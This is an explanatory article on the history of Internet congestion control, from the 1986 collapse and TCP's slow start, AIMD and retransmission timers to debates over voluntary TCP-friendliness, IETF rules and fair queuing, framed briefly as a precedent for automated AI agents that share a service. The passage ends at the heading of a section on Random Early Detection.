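# Internet congestion collapse and voluntary congestion control as a precedent for automated agents

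## The 1986 congestion collapse and how TCP learned to slow down

Congestion control keeps senders from putting more data into a network than it can carry. On the Internet, most of this work happens in the computers at the edges, which send more slowly when they detect signs of overload. The early Internet had no such mechanism, and in October 1986 it suffered the first of a series of congestion collapses, in which the links were busy but almost no useful data arrived. Jacobson and Karels set out the remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). It was a change to the software of the sending computers, and it spread although nothing forced anyone to run it. Independent machines have shared the Internet's limited capacity this way for nearly four decades. That makes the episode a precedent for other automated programs that compete for a shared service, including AI agents, in which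 a language model chooses and carries out actions such as web requests.

### Packets, queues and retransmission

The Internet carries data in packets, small units that the network forwards one at a time. A one-megabyte file becomes about two thousand packets of 512 bytes, each with a header that gives its destination. Routers, which engineers in the 1980s called gateways, join one link to the next. When packets arrive at a router faster than the outgoing link can take them, the router stores the surplus in a queue. Its memory is finite, so if the queue keeps growing, the router has to discard packets. The simplest design is the drop-tail queue, which sends packets in the order they arrived and discards any that arrive while it is full.

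The Internet Protocol (IP), which governs this forwarding, does not guarantee delivery. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which runs on the two end computers, provides reliability. The receiver returns an acknowledgement for data that has arrived. The time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement is the round-trip time (RTT). If the sender's timer expires before the acknowledgement arrives, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again.

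Waiting for each acknowledgement before sending the next packet would leave the path mostly idle, so TCP lets a certain amount of unacknowledged data, called the window, travel at once. In the original design, the receiver set the window size to protect its own memory, and the rule did not account for the state of the network.

A connection's window should match the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that fills the path without a queue. The BDP is the round-trip time multiplied by the capacity of the bottleneck, the link on the path that limits the flows crossing it, where a flow is the packets of one connection. The long-distance lines of the ARPANET, the research network at the core of the early Internet, ran at 56 kilobits per second. With a round-trip time of half a second, the BDP of such a line is 28,000 bits, or about seven packets of 512 bytes. A smaller window leaves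 the line idle part of the time, and a larger one adds no throughput because the excess packets sit in the queue.

### Nagle's warning

The timer can make congestion worse. When it expires, the packet may be lost or still waiting in a long queue, and the sender cannot tell which. Resending a packet that is only late lengthens the queue, which delays other packets and sets off more timers.

John Nagle, an engineer at Ford Aerospace, had watched this happen on his company's private network, whose links ran from 1,200 bits per second to 10 million. In *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks*, Nagle (1984) named the process and described its stages. A sudden load, such as a large file transfer, raises the round-trip time faster than senders can update their estimates of it. Once the round-trip time exceeds a sender's longest retransmission interval, that sender puts more and more copies of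 the same packets into the network. The routers' memory fills, and they begin to drop packets. Eventually every packet crosses the network several times, and although some copy of each arrives, throughput falls to a small fraction of normal.

The collapsed state is also stable. When Nagle and his colleagues deliberately pushed their own network into it, the network stayed there. Senders respond to the delay by sending duplicate packets, which prolong the delay, so the network does not recover after the original burst ends. Adding memory to the routers does not help. It postpones the first dropped packet, but round-trip times grow longer, and when collapse comes, an even larger share of the packets are duplicates.

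The ARPANET had mostly escaped this because it had a lot of spare capacity and its switching nodes could limit traffic from the computers attached to them. Nagle warned that neither protection would last as the network split and joined up with slower ones. He described a case from late 1983 in which a software bug made one ARPANET computer retransmit the same packet as fast as the network would accept it. The router between the ARPANET and Ford's network kept sending the computer "source quench" messages, the existing signal to slow down, but it ignored them. Ford was effectively cut off from the ARPANET for several hours, until the computer crashed.

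### Two routes to collapse

Congestion collapse can also happen without duplicates, when packets use capacity on a busy link that another flow needed and are then dropped at a slower link further on. *Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000) illustrates this with a simulation of four flows on a shared link of 1.5 megabits per second. Three of them use TCP and slow down when they lose packets. The fourth uses UDP, a simpler protocol with no congestion control, and its last link carries only 128 kilobits per second, about 9% of the shared link's capacity. Anything it sends above that rate is wasted. The simulation measures goodput, the rate at which useful data reaches the receivers.

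| UDP sending rate | UDP goodput | TCP goodput | Total goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| 8.8 | 8.4 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 52.6 | 8.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 87.6 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 131.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

All figures are percentages of the shared link's capacity. Beyond the second row, the UDP sender gains nothing by sending faster, but doing so reduces the total from about 95% to 11%. The TCP flows make this easy because they back off and leave room for the UDP traffic.

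Collapse from undelivered packets ends once the load falls, as Floyd and Fall noted in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (1998), whereas Nagle's kind, in which duplicates fill the network, can persist. They still considered undelivered packets the largest unresolved danger then, because better timers had mostly fixed the problem of duplicates and more and more applications were sending without congestion control. Duplicates can also come from above TCP. The slides *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet* compare needless retransmission to users hitting "Reload" on a slow web page.

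### October 1986

The collapse that made the problem urgent was the kind Nagle had described. The data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*, a history from ESnet, the research network that the laboratory now hosts, puts the low point at 320 bits per second. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, the number of bits in a byte, so one of them may well be a units error. At either speed, the connection was nearly useless, and mail that had taken minutes took a day.

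Van Jacobson worked at the laboratory, and Michael Karels belonged to the university group that developed the Berkeley Unix operating system, which had its own TCP code. According to ESnet, they spent six months trying to understand why the Internet was failing, and made more progress once they asked how it had ever worked. Workstations were sending data at 10 megabits per second into 56-kilobit-per-second lines, and when packets failed to get through, the workstations immediately sent them again.

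They attributed most of the fault to how programmers had implemented TCP, and much less to the protocol itself. They found the errors using the principle of conservation of packets, which says that a connection running steadily with a full window should put a new packet into the network only when an old one leaves. If every connection did this, the number of packets in transit could not grow out of control.

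Acknowledgements make the principle easy to follow. Packets leave the slowest link on the path spaced by the time that link takes to send each one. They reach the receiver with that spacing, and the acknowledgements return with it too. A sender that releases one packet per acknowledgement therefore matches the link's speed without measuring it. Jacobson and Karels called this self-clocking.

In their analysis, packet conservation can fail in three ways: a connection never reaches its steady state, a sender injects a new packet before an old one has left, or limits along the path make the steady state impossible to reach. Slow start addresses the first failure, a better timer the second, and congestion avoidance the third.

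### Slow start

A new connection has no acknowledgements to pace it, and older versions of TCP started by sending a whole window of packets at once. When a computer on a 10-megabit local network did this over a 56-kilobit line, the first router received a burst of eight packets at about 200 times the speed of the path. This often caused the connection to retransmit continuously.

The new code gave each sender a congestion window, which limits how much unacknowledged data it can have in transit. The receiver sets a separate limit, and the sender uses the smaller of the two. The congestion window starts at one packet and grows by one packet for each acknowledgement, so it doubles every round trip. This procedure is called slow start, although its growth is exponential. It reaches a window of W packets after about log₂ W round trips and never sends at more than twice the rate the path can carry.

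Jacobson and Karels ran the old and new TCP code between the same two workstations, over the same path at the same time of day, with 20 kilobytes per second available. The old code delivered 7 kilobytes per second and sent some of the data five times. The new code delivered 16 over a ten-second trace, including two seconds spent building up to full speed, and would have averaged 19 over a minute.

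### The retransmission timer

The original TCP specification had senders keep a running average of the round-trip time and suggested a timeout of twice that average. But queuing delay becomes longer and more variable as load rises. Both the mean and the variation grow roughly as 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the load as a fraction of capacity. At 75% load, round-trip times can be expected to vary by a factor of sixteen. A timeout of twice the mean works for loads of up to about 30%. Above that, the sender retransmits packets that are merely late, just when the network has no room for them, which Jacobson and Karels compared to "pouring gasoline on a fire".

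Their timer tracks the variation too. Let A be the average round-trip time, D the average deviation from it, and M a new measurement. The sender computes the error M − A, adds one eighth of it to A, and moves D a quarter of the way towards the size of the error. The timeout is then

timeout = A + 4D.

Suppose the average round trip takes 1 second. If measurements typically deviate from that by 0.1 seconds, the timeout is 1.4 seconds, shorter than the 2 seconds under the old rule. If they deviate by 0.5 seconds, the timeout is 3 seconds, and the sender waits when the old rule would have made it retransmit too early. The first version of the paper multiplied the deviation by 2. A later version doubled the multiplier to 4 because connections over slow dial-up lines still retransmitted needlessly at startup.

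If the retransmitted packet is not acknowledged either, the sender doubles the timeout, and doubles it again after each further failure, a rule called exponential backoff. Jacobson and Karels left the proof to others, but their intuition was that an overloaded network behaves roughly like a linear system, whose disturbances grow exponentially, so the damping has to be exponential too. They add in a footnote that even exponential backoff does not guarantee stability with an infinite population of users.

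### Congestion avoidance and AIMD

With a reliable timer, a timeout almost always means a lost packet. On most paths at the time, far fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit, so a lost packet almost always meant a full queue somewhere. Senders could therefore treat a timeout as a sign of congestion on any existing network, without changes to its routers.

How a sender should respond follows from a small model of the queue. If L is the average queue length over an interval of about one round trip, then under congestion

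Lₙ = N + γLₙ₋₁,

where N stands for newly arriving traffic and γ for the share of the last interval's load that carries over, including the retransmissions it causes. When γ is large the queue grows exponentially, and the senders have to throttle back at least as fast. Subtracting a fixed amount each time will not do that. Multiplying by a fraction will.

Growth is a different matter. A sender that uses less than its share gets no signal of that, so it has to probe for spare capacity by increasing its window. Filling a network is easy and draining it is slow, which makes overshooting expensive, so the probing should proceed in small constant steps. The resulting rule is additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD):

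- with no sign of congestion, add one packet to the window per round trip;
- on congestion, cut the window in half.

The rule's constants have a weaker basis than its form. "Congestion Avoidance and Control" describes its argument for halving the window after a loss as "handwaving". A loss in a steady connection probably means that one new connection has arrived, leaving each of the two with half the capacity. The paper also describes the increase of one packet per round trip as almost certainly too large. Yet these two numbers became the standard for judging later algorithms. A flow is TCP-friendly if it sends no faster than a standard TCP flow would under the same conditions.

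Jacobson and Karels tested their changes to TCP together, using four simultaneous one-megabyte transfers over a microwave link of 230 kilobits per second. With the old code, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions, one transfer got almost no bandwidth, and about a quarter of the link's capacity went to unneeded packets. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the link carried useful data at full speed. Two transfers still ran faster than the others, at 8 kilobytes per second compared with 4.5. They traced the difference to older software at the receiving end.

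These tests help show how much senders sacrificed by adopting the new code. The old behaviour hurt the sender as well as its neighbours, and a machine that switched to slow start more than doubled its throughput. A more careful timer also keeps a sender from wasting its share of the link. Halving the window after a loss is harder to explain by self-interest, because anyone on the link can use the capacity it frees.

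### Why AIMD leads to equal shares

A network can avoid collapse and still divide its capacity unfairly. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain, at Digital Equipment Corporation, had studied fairness for a related scheme in which routers set a bit in packet headers when load passes the desired level. Jacobson and Karels had heard Jain present the scheme and copied the form of its rule for adjusting the sending window, though they cut the window to one half where Jain's group cut it to seven eighths.

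Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, considered users who share one bottleneck and receive a single bit of feedback: raise your load, or lower it. No user has any information about the others. A user can respond by adding or subtracting a constant, or by multiplying by a factor, which gives four simple combinations. To score the outcome for n users with rates x₁ to xₙ, they used a fairness index,

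F = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²),

which is 1 when all the rates are equal and 1/n when one user has everything.

Suppose two flows of 10 and 70 units fill a link with a capacity of 80, so both halve. Each then grows by one unit per round trip until the link is full again, which takes 20 round trips.

| Moment | Flow A | Flow B | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 10 | 70 | 60 | 0.64 |
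| Both halve | 5 | 35 | 30 | 0.64 |
| Link full again | 25 | 55 | 30 | 0.88 |
| Both halve | 12.5 | 27.5 | 15 | 0.88 |
| Link full again | 32.5 | 47.5 | 15 | 0.97 |

Each joint cut halves the gap, from 60 to 30 to 15, because the larger flow loses more. The index stays the same during a cut, since both flows shrink in proportion. It rises during the growth that follows, because both flows add the same amount and the smaller one therefore grows by a larger proportion. If both flows subtracted a constant instead, the gap would stay at 60. If both growth and cuts were multiplicative, flow B would always have seven times as much as flow A. Chiu and Jain proved more generally that, among linear rules that use only the one-bit signal, the decrease has to be multiplicative and the increase needs an additive part, and that a purely additive increase reaches fairness fastest.

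The proof assumes that all users receive the same signal and react in step. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call that assumption unrealistic. On a real link, a full queue may drop one flow's packet but not another's. A flow that adds one packet per round trip also grows more slowly on a long path, so among TCP flows at one bottleneck, those with shorter round trips get more of the capacity. The proof also assumes that every user follows the rule. If flow B in the example stayed at 70, flow A would go on halving while B lost nothing. Jacobson and Karels said that senders could keep the total within capacity, but only routers, where the flows meet, had the information to enforce fair shares.

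### From Berkeley Unix to an Internet requirement

The code shipped in Berkeley Unix, and two versions of the algorithm are named after its releases. As Stevens recounts in *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms* (1997), 4.3BSD Tahoe introduced fast retransmit. A receiver that gets a packet out of order repeats its last acknowledgement. Three such duplicates in a row are strong evidence that a packet is missing, so the sender retransmits it without waiting for the timer. Tahoe then returned to slow start from a single packet. The next release, 4.3BSD Reno, added fast recovery. Duplicate acknowledgements show that packets are still getting through, so the sender only halves its window and continues from there. Reno is still the usual name for the combination of slow start at the beginning and after a timeout, growth of one packet per round trip,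 and halving the window when duplicates reveal a loss.

In October 1989 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the Internet's technical standards, published Braden's *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, its rules for connected computers. The rules required every TCP implementation to include slow start and congestion avoidance. The IETF's 1999 standard, *TCP Congestion Control*, added that a sender may be more cautious than these algorithms but "MUST NOT be more aggressive". This rule defines a correct TCP but doesn't prevent a computer from running an incorrect one, and Stevens found that many implementations added a little too much to the window on each acknowledgement.

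*How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, a Systems Approach essay by two textbook authors, says the fix spread quickly because few operating systems needed the change and the people who could make it were a small community. Engineers could test an idea by editing the code on a couple of machines, and nothing inside the network had to change.

Reno's weakness showed as links became faster. On a path of 10 gigabits per second with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, the bandwidth-delay product is about 83,000 packets of 1,500 bytes. After one loss Reno drops to half of that and climbs back by one packet per round trip, which takes well over an hour. CUBIC, the algorithm that Xu, Ha and colleagues specify in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, cuts the window by 30% instead of 50% and then lets it grow as a cubic function of the time t since the cut:

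W(t) = C(t − K)³ + Wmax.

Here Wmax is the window at the last loss, K is the time needed to return to it, and C is a constant, normally 0.4. The window grows quickly at first, flattens out near Wmax, and speeds up again if no loss follows. On the same 10-gigabit path, it returns to its old size in about 40 seconds. Where the bandwidth-delay product is small and Reno would grow faster, CUBIC follows an estimate of Reno's window instead. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that flows take longer to reach equal shares because CUBIC cuts the window less than Reno does. CUBIC's cut shrinks a gap of 60 units between two flows to 42, while Reno's halving would shrink it to 30.

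CUBIC is now the default in Linux, Windows and Apple's systems. It is sometimes more aggressive than the older standard allowed, and the makers of those systems adopted it without going through the IETF's procedure for evaluating new algorithms. The IETF later made it a standard, based on more than a decade of use, and amended the old limit to allow it.

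## The view that a shared norm kept the Internet stable

More than a decade after the collapses, Floyd and Fall still found no concrete incentive for an individual user to slow down after packet loss. In some cases, users got a larger share of the link by skipping congestion control. Most traffic slowed down anyway. If neither penalties nor prices explain that, the reason may be a norm among the people who wrote networking software, who believed that a correct program slows down and expected the same of one another.

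The IETF put the norm in writing in 1989, when it made congestion avoidance a requirement. Jamshid Mahdavi and Sally Floyd promoted it through *The TCP-Friendly Website*. The site, hosted by the research centre ICIR, collected congestion control methods for programs that did not use TCP, such as audio and video players, and advised that all applications, however small, should adapt to congestion.

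### Felten's puzzle

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explained why this restraint is surprising in a 2003 post, *Congestion Control and the Tragedy of the Commons*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The tragedy of the commons is the ruin of a shared resource that everyone can use and nobody limits. Felten wrote that everyone on the Internet is better off if everyone backs off, but backing off is voluntary, and each user has a selfish reason to grab as much bandwidth as possible instead. By that reasoning the system "ought to fail spectacularly", but it had not.

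He considered three answers: most people don't know how to cheat, Microsoft makes the choice for most of them and wants a useful Internet, or people are more altruistic online than elsewhere. He thought the last unlikely. He objected to the first two because someone else could write "booster" software that didn't back off and sell it to people who wanted faster downloads. The buyers wouldn't need to know how to cheat, and Microsoft wouldn't be making the choice for them.

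Felten summarised the responses in *Reader Replies on Congestion and the Commons*. Several readers thought he had overestimated the gain from cheating. They argued that most congestion occurs on the line to a user's home or to a server, where a cheater mainly takes capacity from himself. Others expected Internet providers to start dropping cheaters' packets if cheating spread. Felten replied that a greedy user would then cheat until the providers reacted, yet few users were cheating. He concluded that some mystery remained, though less than he had thought.

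### Who makes the choice

One reason the norm held is that users rarely decide whether to follow it. TCP is built into the operating system, and hardly anyone changes it. Robert Lucky, a former vice president for applied research at Telcordia, wrote in a column for IEEE Spectrum that the vast majority of Internet users are undoubtedly unaware of how courteously their computers behave. In a later post, *Discrimination, Congestion, and Cooperation*, Felten described software developers as users' proxies in this decision. The choice of how to use the commons therefore falls to a handful of operating system makers instead of millions of users.

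It does not explain why those makers chose restraint. Felten suggested that Microsoft, with so many customers online, wants the network to work. The strength of this incentive depends on the maker's size. Suppose 100 flows share a link in proportion to how aggressive they are, and one company's software controls 90 of them. If the company makes all 90 twice as aggressive, each gets 2/190 of the link instead of 1/100, a gain of about 5%. Its customers are mostly taking capacity from each other, and the harm from extra congestion can easily outweigh that gain. If a company that controls a single flow doubles its aggressiveness, that flow gets 2/101 of the link, a gain of 98%. A newcomer, which is the kind of company that would sell a booster, therefore has much more to gain from cheating than the dominant maker does.

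Two of Felten's readers, Carl Witty and Karl-Friedrich Lenz, made a similar argument about large servers. The sender controls the transmission rate, and most downloads come from big sites, so these sites are the most likely to cheat. But they also have a business interest in keeping the network running smoothly.

Lack of skill is a weaker explanation, because one skilled programmer could write a cheating version of TCP for others to copy. Most people cannot alter TCP themselves, since that means altering the operating system, and some of Felten's readers pointed out that a crude cheat who sends at full speed will clog his own connection. Felten thought a more careful cheat could still gain by backing off more slowly than normal or by skipping slow start. Lucky guessed that people with the necessary skill may see cheating as bad behaviour.

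Personal acquaintance may have helped in the early years. In the blog post *A Beautiful Explanation of TCP Fairness*, the engineer Jenkins writes that you could probably have phoned an offender's lab and asked them to back off a little. This had limits even then, since the faulty computer that cut Ford off from the ARPANET in 1983 kept transmitting for hours until it crashed. By the late 1990s, Floyd and Fall no longer considered the Internet a small, closely knit community, and they thought it impractical to rely on every developer to include congestion control. Acquaintance can explain how the norm started, but it can't explain why restraint continued after the Internet outgrew that community.

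Floyd and Fall accepted that standards bodies and fellow engineers put some pressure on protocol designers and software vendors. A growing consensus that congestion control was fundamental to the Internet's health gave designers and vendors some social incentive not to release products without it. But Floyd and Fall did not think this was enough. They drew on *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Robert Axelrod's study of the conditions under which cooperation can last. Cooperation often survives because people can respond to those who cheat them, but Internet users have no information about the others competing with them for bandwidth. A sender whose packets disappear cannot tell who caused the congestion, let alone retaliate. Floyd and Fall concluded that the incentive to cooperate would have to come from the network itself.

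Their argument is strong against the idea that users keep one another in line. It is weaker against the idea that implementers do, since they are few and can test each other's software. By 1999, for example, engineers had published a catalogue of known faults in TCP implementations. If peer pressure kept the Internet stable, it worked mainly among implementers.

### The booster products

Booster software of the kind Felten described did exist. Three of his readers pointed to "Internet accelerator" utilities. Felten noted that these did not seem to come from mainstream vendors and that users might distrust them. Another reader, Wim Lewis, suggested that the utilities might work by opening several connections and downloading parts of a file in parallel.

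This trick leaves TCP unchanged. Floyd had already described it in 2000 as a well-known way to get more aggressive performance, and some web browsers had used it. She also worried that a vendor might make TCP itself more aggressive to advertise a "faster TCP". Competitors would have to respond, and the resulting spiral could bring back chronic congestion. She expected the same spiral if browsers competed by opening more and more connections.

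The accelerators count against the strongest version of the norm explanation, because some developers were willing to sell users more than their fair share. But if Lewis was right about how the accelerators worked, each connection still slowed down after a loss, so the sellers got around the norm without breaking the rule for any single connection. Whether that was cheating depends on whether the norm limits each connection or each user's total share.

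### What TCP-friendliness requires

The norm's most precise form is TCP-friendliness, the rule that a flow should not outpace standard TCP. Floyd and Fall expressed the limit as a formula:

rate ≈ 1.22 × packet size / (RTT × √loss).

Here loss is the fraction of packets that the network drops. The formula follows from AIMD. Suppose a flow loses one packet each time its window reaches W packets. It halves its window to W/2 and then adds one packet per round trip, so it needs W/2 round trips to get back to W. Its average window during that time is 3W/4, so it sends about

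(W/2) × (3W/4) = 3W²/8

packets for each one it loses. The loss rate p is therefore 8/(3W²), which gives W = √(8/(3p)). The average rate of 3W/4 packets per round trip then works out as √(3/2)/√p, and √(3/2) is about 1.22.

For example, with packets of 1,500 bytes (12,000 bits), a round-trip time of 0.1 seconds and a loss rate of 1%, the limit is 1.22 × 12,000 / (0.1 × √0.01), or about 1.46 megabits per second. The table shows the limit under different conditions.

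| Round-trip time | Loss rate | TCP-friendly limit (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1% | 1.46 |
| 100 ms | 4% | 0.73 |
| 50 ms | 1% | 2.93 |
| 100 ms | 0.01% | 14.6 |

The permitted rate halves if the loss rate quadruples, and doubles if the round-trip time halves. A video program that does not use TCP can measure loss and round-trip time and stay within the limit without copying TCP's behaviour packet by packet.

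The formula also has gaps. It assumes at most one loss in each window, but a full queue often drops several packets together. An outside observer usually doesn't know a flow's round-trip time, so a flow on a short path can appear to exceed the limit when it doesn't. The limit also applies to each connection separately, so at 1% loss and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, a program with ten connections can send 14.6 megabits per second while each connection remains TCP-friendly.

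Reno recovers so slowly from a loss on very fast paths that it has trouble using their full capacity. To average 10 gigabits per second over a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a standard TCP flow can lose only about one packet in 4.6 billion. Anyone who wanted to use such a path fully therefore had a reason to depart from the norm, even if they had no wish to take capacity from others.

### How the IETF worded the norm

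The IETF publishes its documents as numbered Requests for Comments (RFCs). An April 2000 draft of Floyd's principles was intended to become an Informational RFC. It was published that September as RFC 2914 with the status of Best Current Practice, which carries a formal recommendation that Informational status does not.

RFC 2914 treats flows as significant threats if they do not slow down at all, or if they slow down but still take more than a standard TCP flow would. It repeats the IETF's warning to designers of protocols for sending data to many receivers that anything more aggressive than TCP would "face a great burden of proof". Floyd expected the same concern to apply to other new protocols. Designers could use methods other than AIMD as long as the long-run result was no more aggressive.

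Floyd also discussed parallel connections. An earlier IETF document had tentatively suggested that fairness should often apply to all the traffic between two computers instead of to each connection, and she left this as a policy question for the community. The web standard of the time already recommended that a program serving one user keep no more than two connections open to any server. The norm therefore covered the accelerators' use of parallel connections, but through a separate recommendation that TCP did not enforce.

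By 2007 researchers had shown that the standard algorithms performed poorly in several environments, including fast networks, and had proposed many alternatives. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Floyd and Allman, 2007), published as RFC 5033, set out how the IETF should judge them. It no longer required strict TCP-friendliness for an algorithm to be published as Experimental. An algorithm that significantly hurt standard traffic "may be suspect", and the community would weigh that harm along with other evidence. To get approval for wide deployment, designers had to assess their algorithm's effect on standard traffic, test it in a range of environments, show that it protected against congestion collapse, and discuss whether people could adopt it gradually. The abstract of each specification had to state whether the algorithm was considered safe to use on the Internet.

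The current version is RFC 9743, by Duke and Fairhurst (2025), in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*. Its main test is harm. The IETF has to consider whether a new algorithm could do more damage to competing flows than the existing standards do, counting added delay and packet loss as well as lost capacity. Other requirements and recommendations include the following:

- Under extreme congestion, the sender should stop, or drop to one packet per round trip and then wait exponentially longer between packets if the congestion persists.
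- The algorithm should avoid long queues and high packet loss.
- Its designers must test it against the standard algorithms, check that it cannot starve other flows, and make sure that it backs off if all feedback stops.
- They should examine what happens when some senders, receivers or routers break the rules.
- An experimental algorithm should not be a default. People should run it only where they are measuring its effects and can switch it off.

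For most of these criteria, Duke and Fairhurst set no numerical threshold. The IETF weighs the evidence and decides whether to publish.

Designers who ignore all this may have to do without the IETF's approval, but RFC 9743 provides for no other penalty. Duke and Fairhurst concede that publication does not control deployment, and they give two examples. CUBIC dates from 2008, and a significant fraction of the Internet's TCP connections already used it by the time anyone submitted a draft to the IETF in 2015. Google's BBR algorithm is also now widely used.

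The rules give designers some reason to deploy an algorithm before seeking standards status. If it is intended for general use, it has to start as Experimental unless they have solid data from Internet-scale deployment, in which case they can seek standards status immediately. The IETF has good reason to prefer real data to simulations, but only someone who already controls a great deal of traffic can easily supply that data.

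### Whom the norm binds

*Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2024) describes TCP-friendliness as an informal requirement that the major Internet companies no longer follow. Google, Amazon, Akamai, Dropbox and Spotify all use BBR, which is not TCP-friendly, for significant portions of their traffic. Brown and colleagues are concerned less about how unfair BBR is than about how little resistance such algorithms met. In slides for an IETF meeting, they note that researchers' fairness concerns "clearly did not prevent" deployment.

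Engineers have kept the more basic part of the norm, the rule against driving a network into collapse, but have loosened the rule against taking more capacity than a standard flow would. The requirement to back off drastically under extreme congestion has nearly the same wording in 2025 as in 2007, while the demand for strict TCP-friendliness is gone. Brown and colleagues also write that every proposed algorithm they know of is compatible with avoiding persistent and significant packet loss.

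A norm is only one possible reason for this difference. Heavy loss also hurts the flow that causes it, and Floyd listed better performance for the sender itself among the reasons to use congestion control. Limiting one's share, however, mainly benefits others. Self-interest therefore also supports the rule that survived, at least when a flow's own rate affects how many packets it loses, which makes it hard to tell how much the norm contributed.

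Any effect the norm had came from persuading very few people. Floyd pointed out that a handful of flows that evade congestion control pose little risk to the Internet as a whole, and that the danger comes from software that does so on many machines. The norm therefore had to reach only the people whose code ran on many machines, and isolated violations did little harm. This concentration also makes the norm fragile, because a single large company can change the behavior of much of the world's traffic by changing its own servers.

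Ordinary users have hardly faced the test that Felten described. In his later post, he suggested that a sense of fairness helps keep them cooperating, because everyone's packets get dropped sooner or later and so everyone takes a turn at slowing down. He added that the average user had probably not thought this through, and that people would be more likely to defect if the network singled them out. One commenter described a case like that. His Internet provider gave web browsing and email priority on its crowded links. Another customer changed the port numbers of his file-sharing software to get around this, bragged about it and advised others to do the same. The commenter spent weeks trying to convince the customer that he was harming others, but the customer disagreed because he believed the provider had created the shortage artificially.

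## The view that routers must enforce fair shares

Some network researchers expect that asking senders to limit their traffic will fail once enough strangers share a link, as it failed with the file-sharing customer. They think restraint is safe only where routers ensure that it benefits the sender. This argument predates the 1986 collapse.

### Nagle's case for separate queues

*On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) showed that a router with unlimited memory still fails under overload. Routers had to discard each packet when its lifetime ran out, after 15 seconds by default. If packets arrive faster than the outgoing link can carry them, the queue grows until the wait nearly equals that lifetime. The packets that get out have about a second left, and the next router discards them, so useful throughput falls to zero. Nagle concluded that the important question was the order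 in which a router sends packets, and that researchers had paid too much attention to how it stores them.

A first-in, first-out queue gives the most capacity to whichever computer sends the most packets. Each computer gains by sending more, so they all have a reason to do it, even though total throughput drops when they all do. Nagle wrote that agreements to behave well can work among a few players but tend to break down as the number grows. Orders from an authority need a clear definition of good behaviour, which is hard to give for a computer seen only from outside. He preferred to change the rules so that the best strategy for each computer was also good for the network.

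Nagle added that although the players were computers running fixed programs, a programmer could still tune a program to benefit one machine. Telephone networks already had this problem. Automatic redialling devices helped their owners get through on busy networks but tied up the equipment that set up calls, and Brazil had banned them. He also saw signs of selfish tuning in the software of one popular workstation maker.

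Nagle proposed giving each source computer its own queue at the router, which would take one packet from each non-empty queue in turn. A computer that sends too fast only lengthens its own queue, where its packets may expire, so its best strategy is to keep exactly one packet waiting. Nagle acknowledged that a malicious computer could forge many source addresses and collect a share for each, and that fairness at each router does not guarantee fairness across the network. He thought the method best suited to choke points, such as the entrance to a long-distance network.

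### Fair queuing

Nagle's design counts packets, so a sender with long packets gets more capacity than one with short packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker corrected this in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989). Their standard was max-min fairness, under which nobody gets more than they ask for and, within that limit, the smallest share is as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on.

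Suppose three senders ask for 2, 5 and 10 units of a link that carries 12. An equal split would offer each of them 4. The first sender wants only 2, which leaves 10 units for the other two, or 5 each. The second sender then gets all it asked for, and the third gets half of its request. The table compares this with a first-in, first-out queue that drops the same fraction of everyone's packets.

| Amounts requested | First-in, first-out shares | Fair queuing shares |
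|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10 | 1.4, 3.5, 7.1 | 2, 5, 5 |
| 2, 5, 30 | 0.6, 1.6, 9.7 | 2, 5, 5 |

When the third sender triples its demand in the ordinary queue, it gains bandwidth and the other two lose more than half of theirs. Under fair queuing, the extra demand doesn't change how much bandwidth any of the three gets.

To produce these shares exactly, a router would have to send one bit from each sender in turn. Real routers send whole packets, so the algorithm calculates when each packet would have finished in the bit-by-bit scheme and sends packets in that order. A packet's finishing number is

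F = max(R, Fprev) + P,

where R is the number of rounds completed when the packet arrives, Fprev is the finishing number of the same sender's previous packet, and P is the packet's length in bits. The router always sends the waiting packet with the lowest F. If one sender has packets of 1,000 bits and another has packets of 500, their finishing numbers run 1,000, 2,000 and 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000. The router therefore sends two short packets for each long one, and both senders get the same number of bits.

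Demers and colleagues simulated a file transfer and an interactive session that shared a router with a source sending at twice the speed of the outgoing line. With a first-in, first-out queue, the file transfer and the interactive session got almost no bandwidth. With fair queuing, both got their fair shares, and the misbehaving source got much less than its own because the algorithm also counted its dropped packets against its share.

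Another simulation mixed file transfers that used Jacobson and Karels's new rules with transfers that used older, less adaptive flow control. The older kind got more throughput than the newer kind in an ordinary queue, but less under fair queuing. Switching to the new rules was therefore "sacrificial" with ordinary routers. This qualifies the gains that Jacobson and Karels measured, because a sender could benefit from a better timer and still get less throughput than senders that had not switched.

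Senders still needed to restrain themselves under fair queuing. When six transfers of the older kind overloaded a router with little memory, useful throughput was still 12% below the optimum because the senders could not slow down enough to avoid losses.

The method also requires deciding who counts as one user. Equal shares per source would penalise a busy file server. Equal shares per destination would let a hostile sender use up its victim's share, and equal shares per program would reward people for running more programs. Demers and colleagues chose pairs of source and destination, although a malicious source could still claim many shares by sending to many destinations. Routers could give some pairs a larger weight, but they called the politics of assigning weights "truly vexing". Demers and colleagues also did not know whether anyone could build affordable fair-queuing routers fast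 enough for optical fibre.

### Random Early Detection

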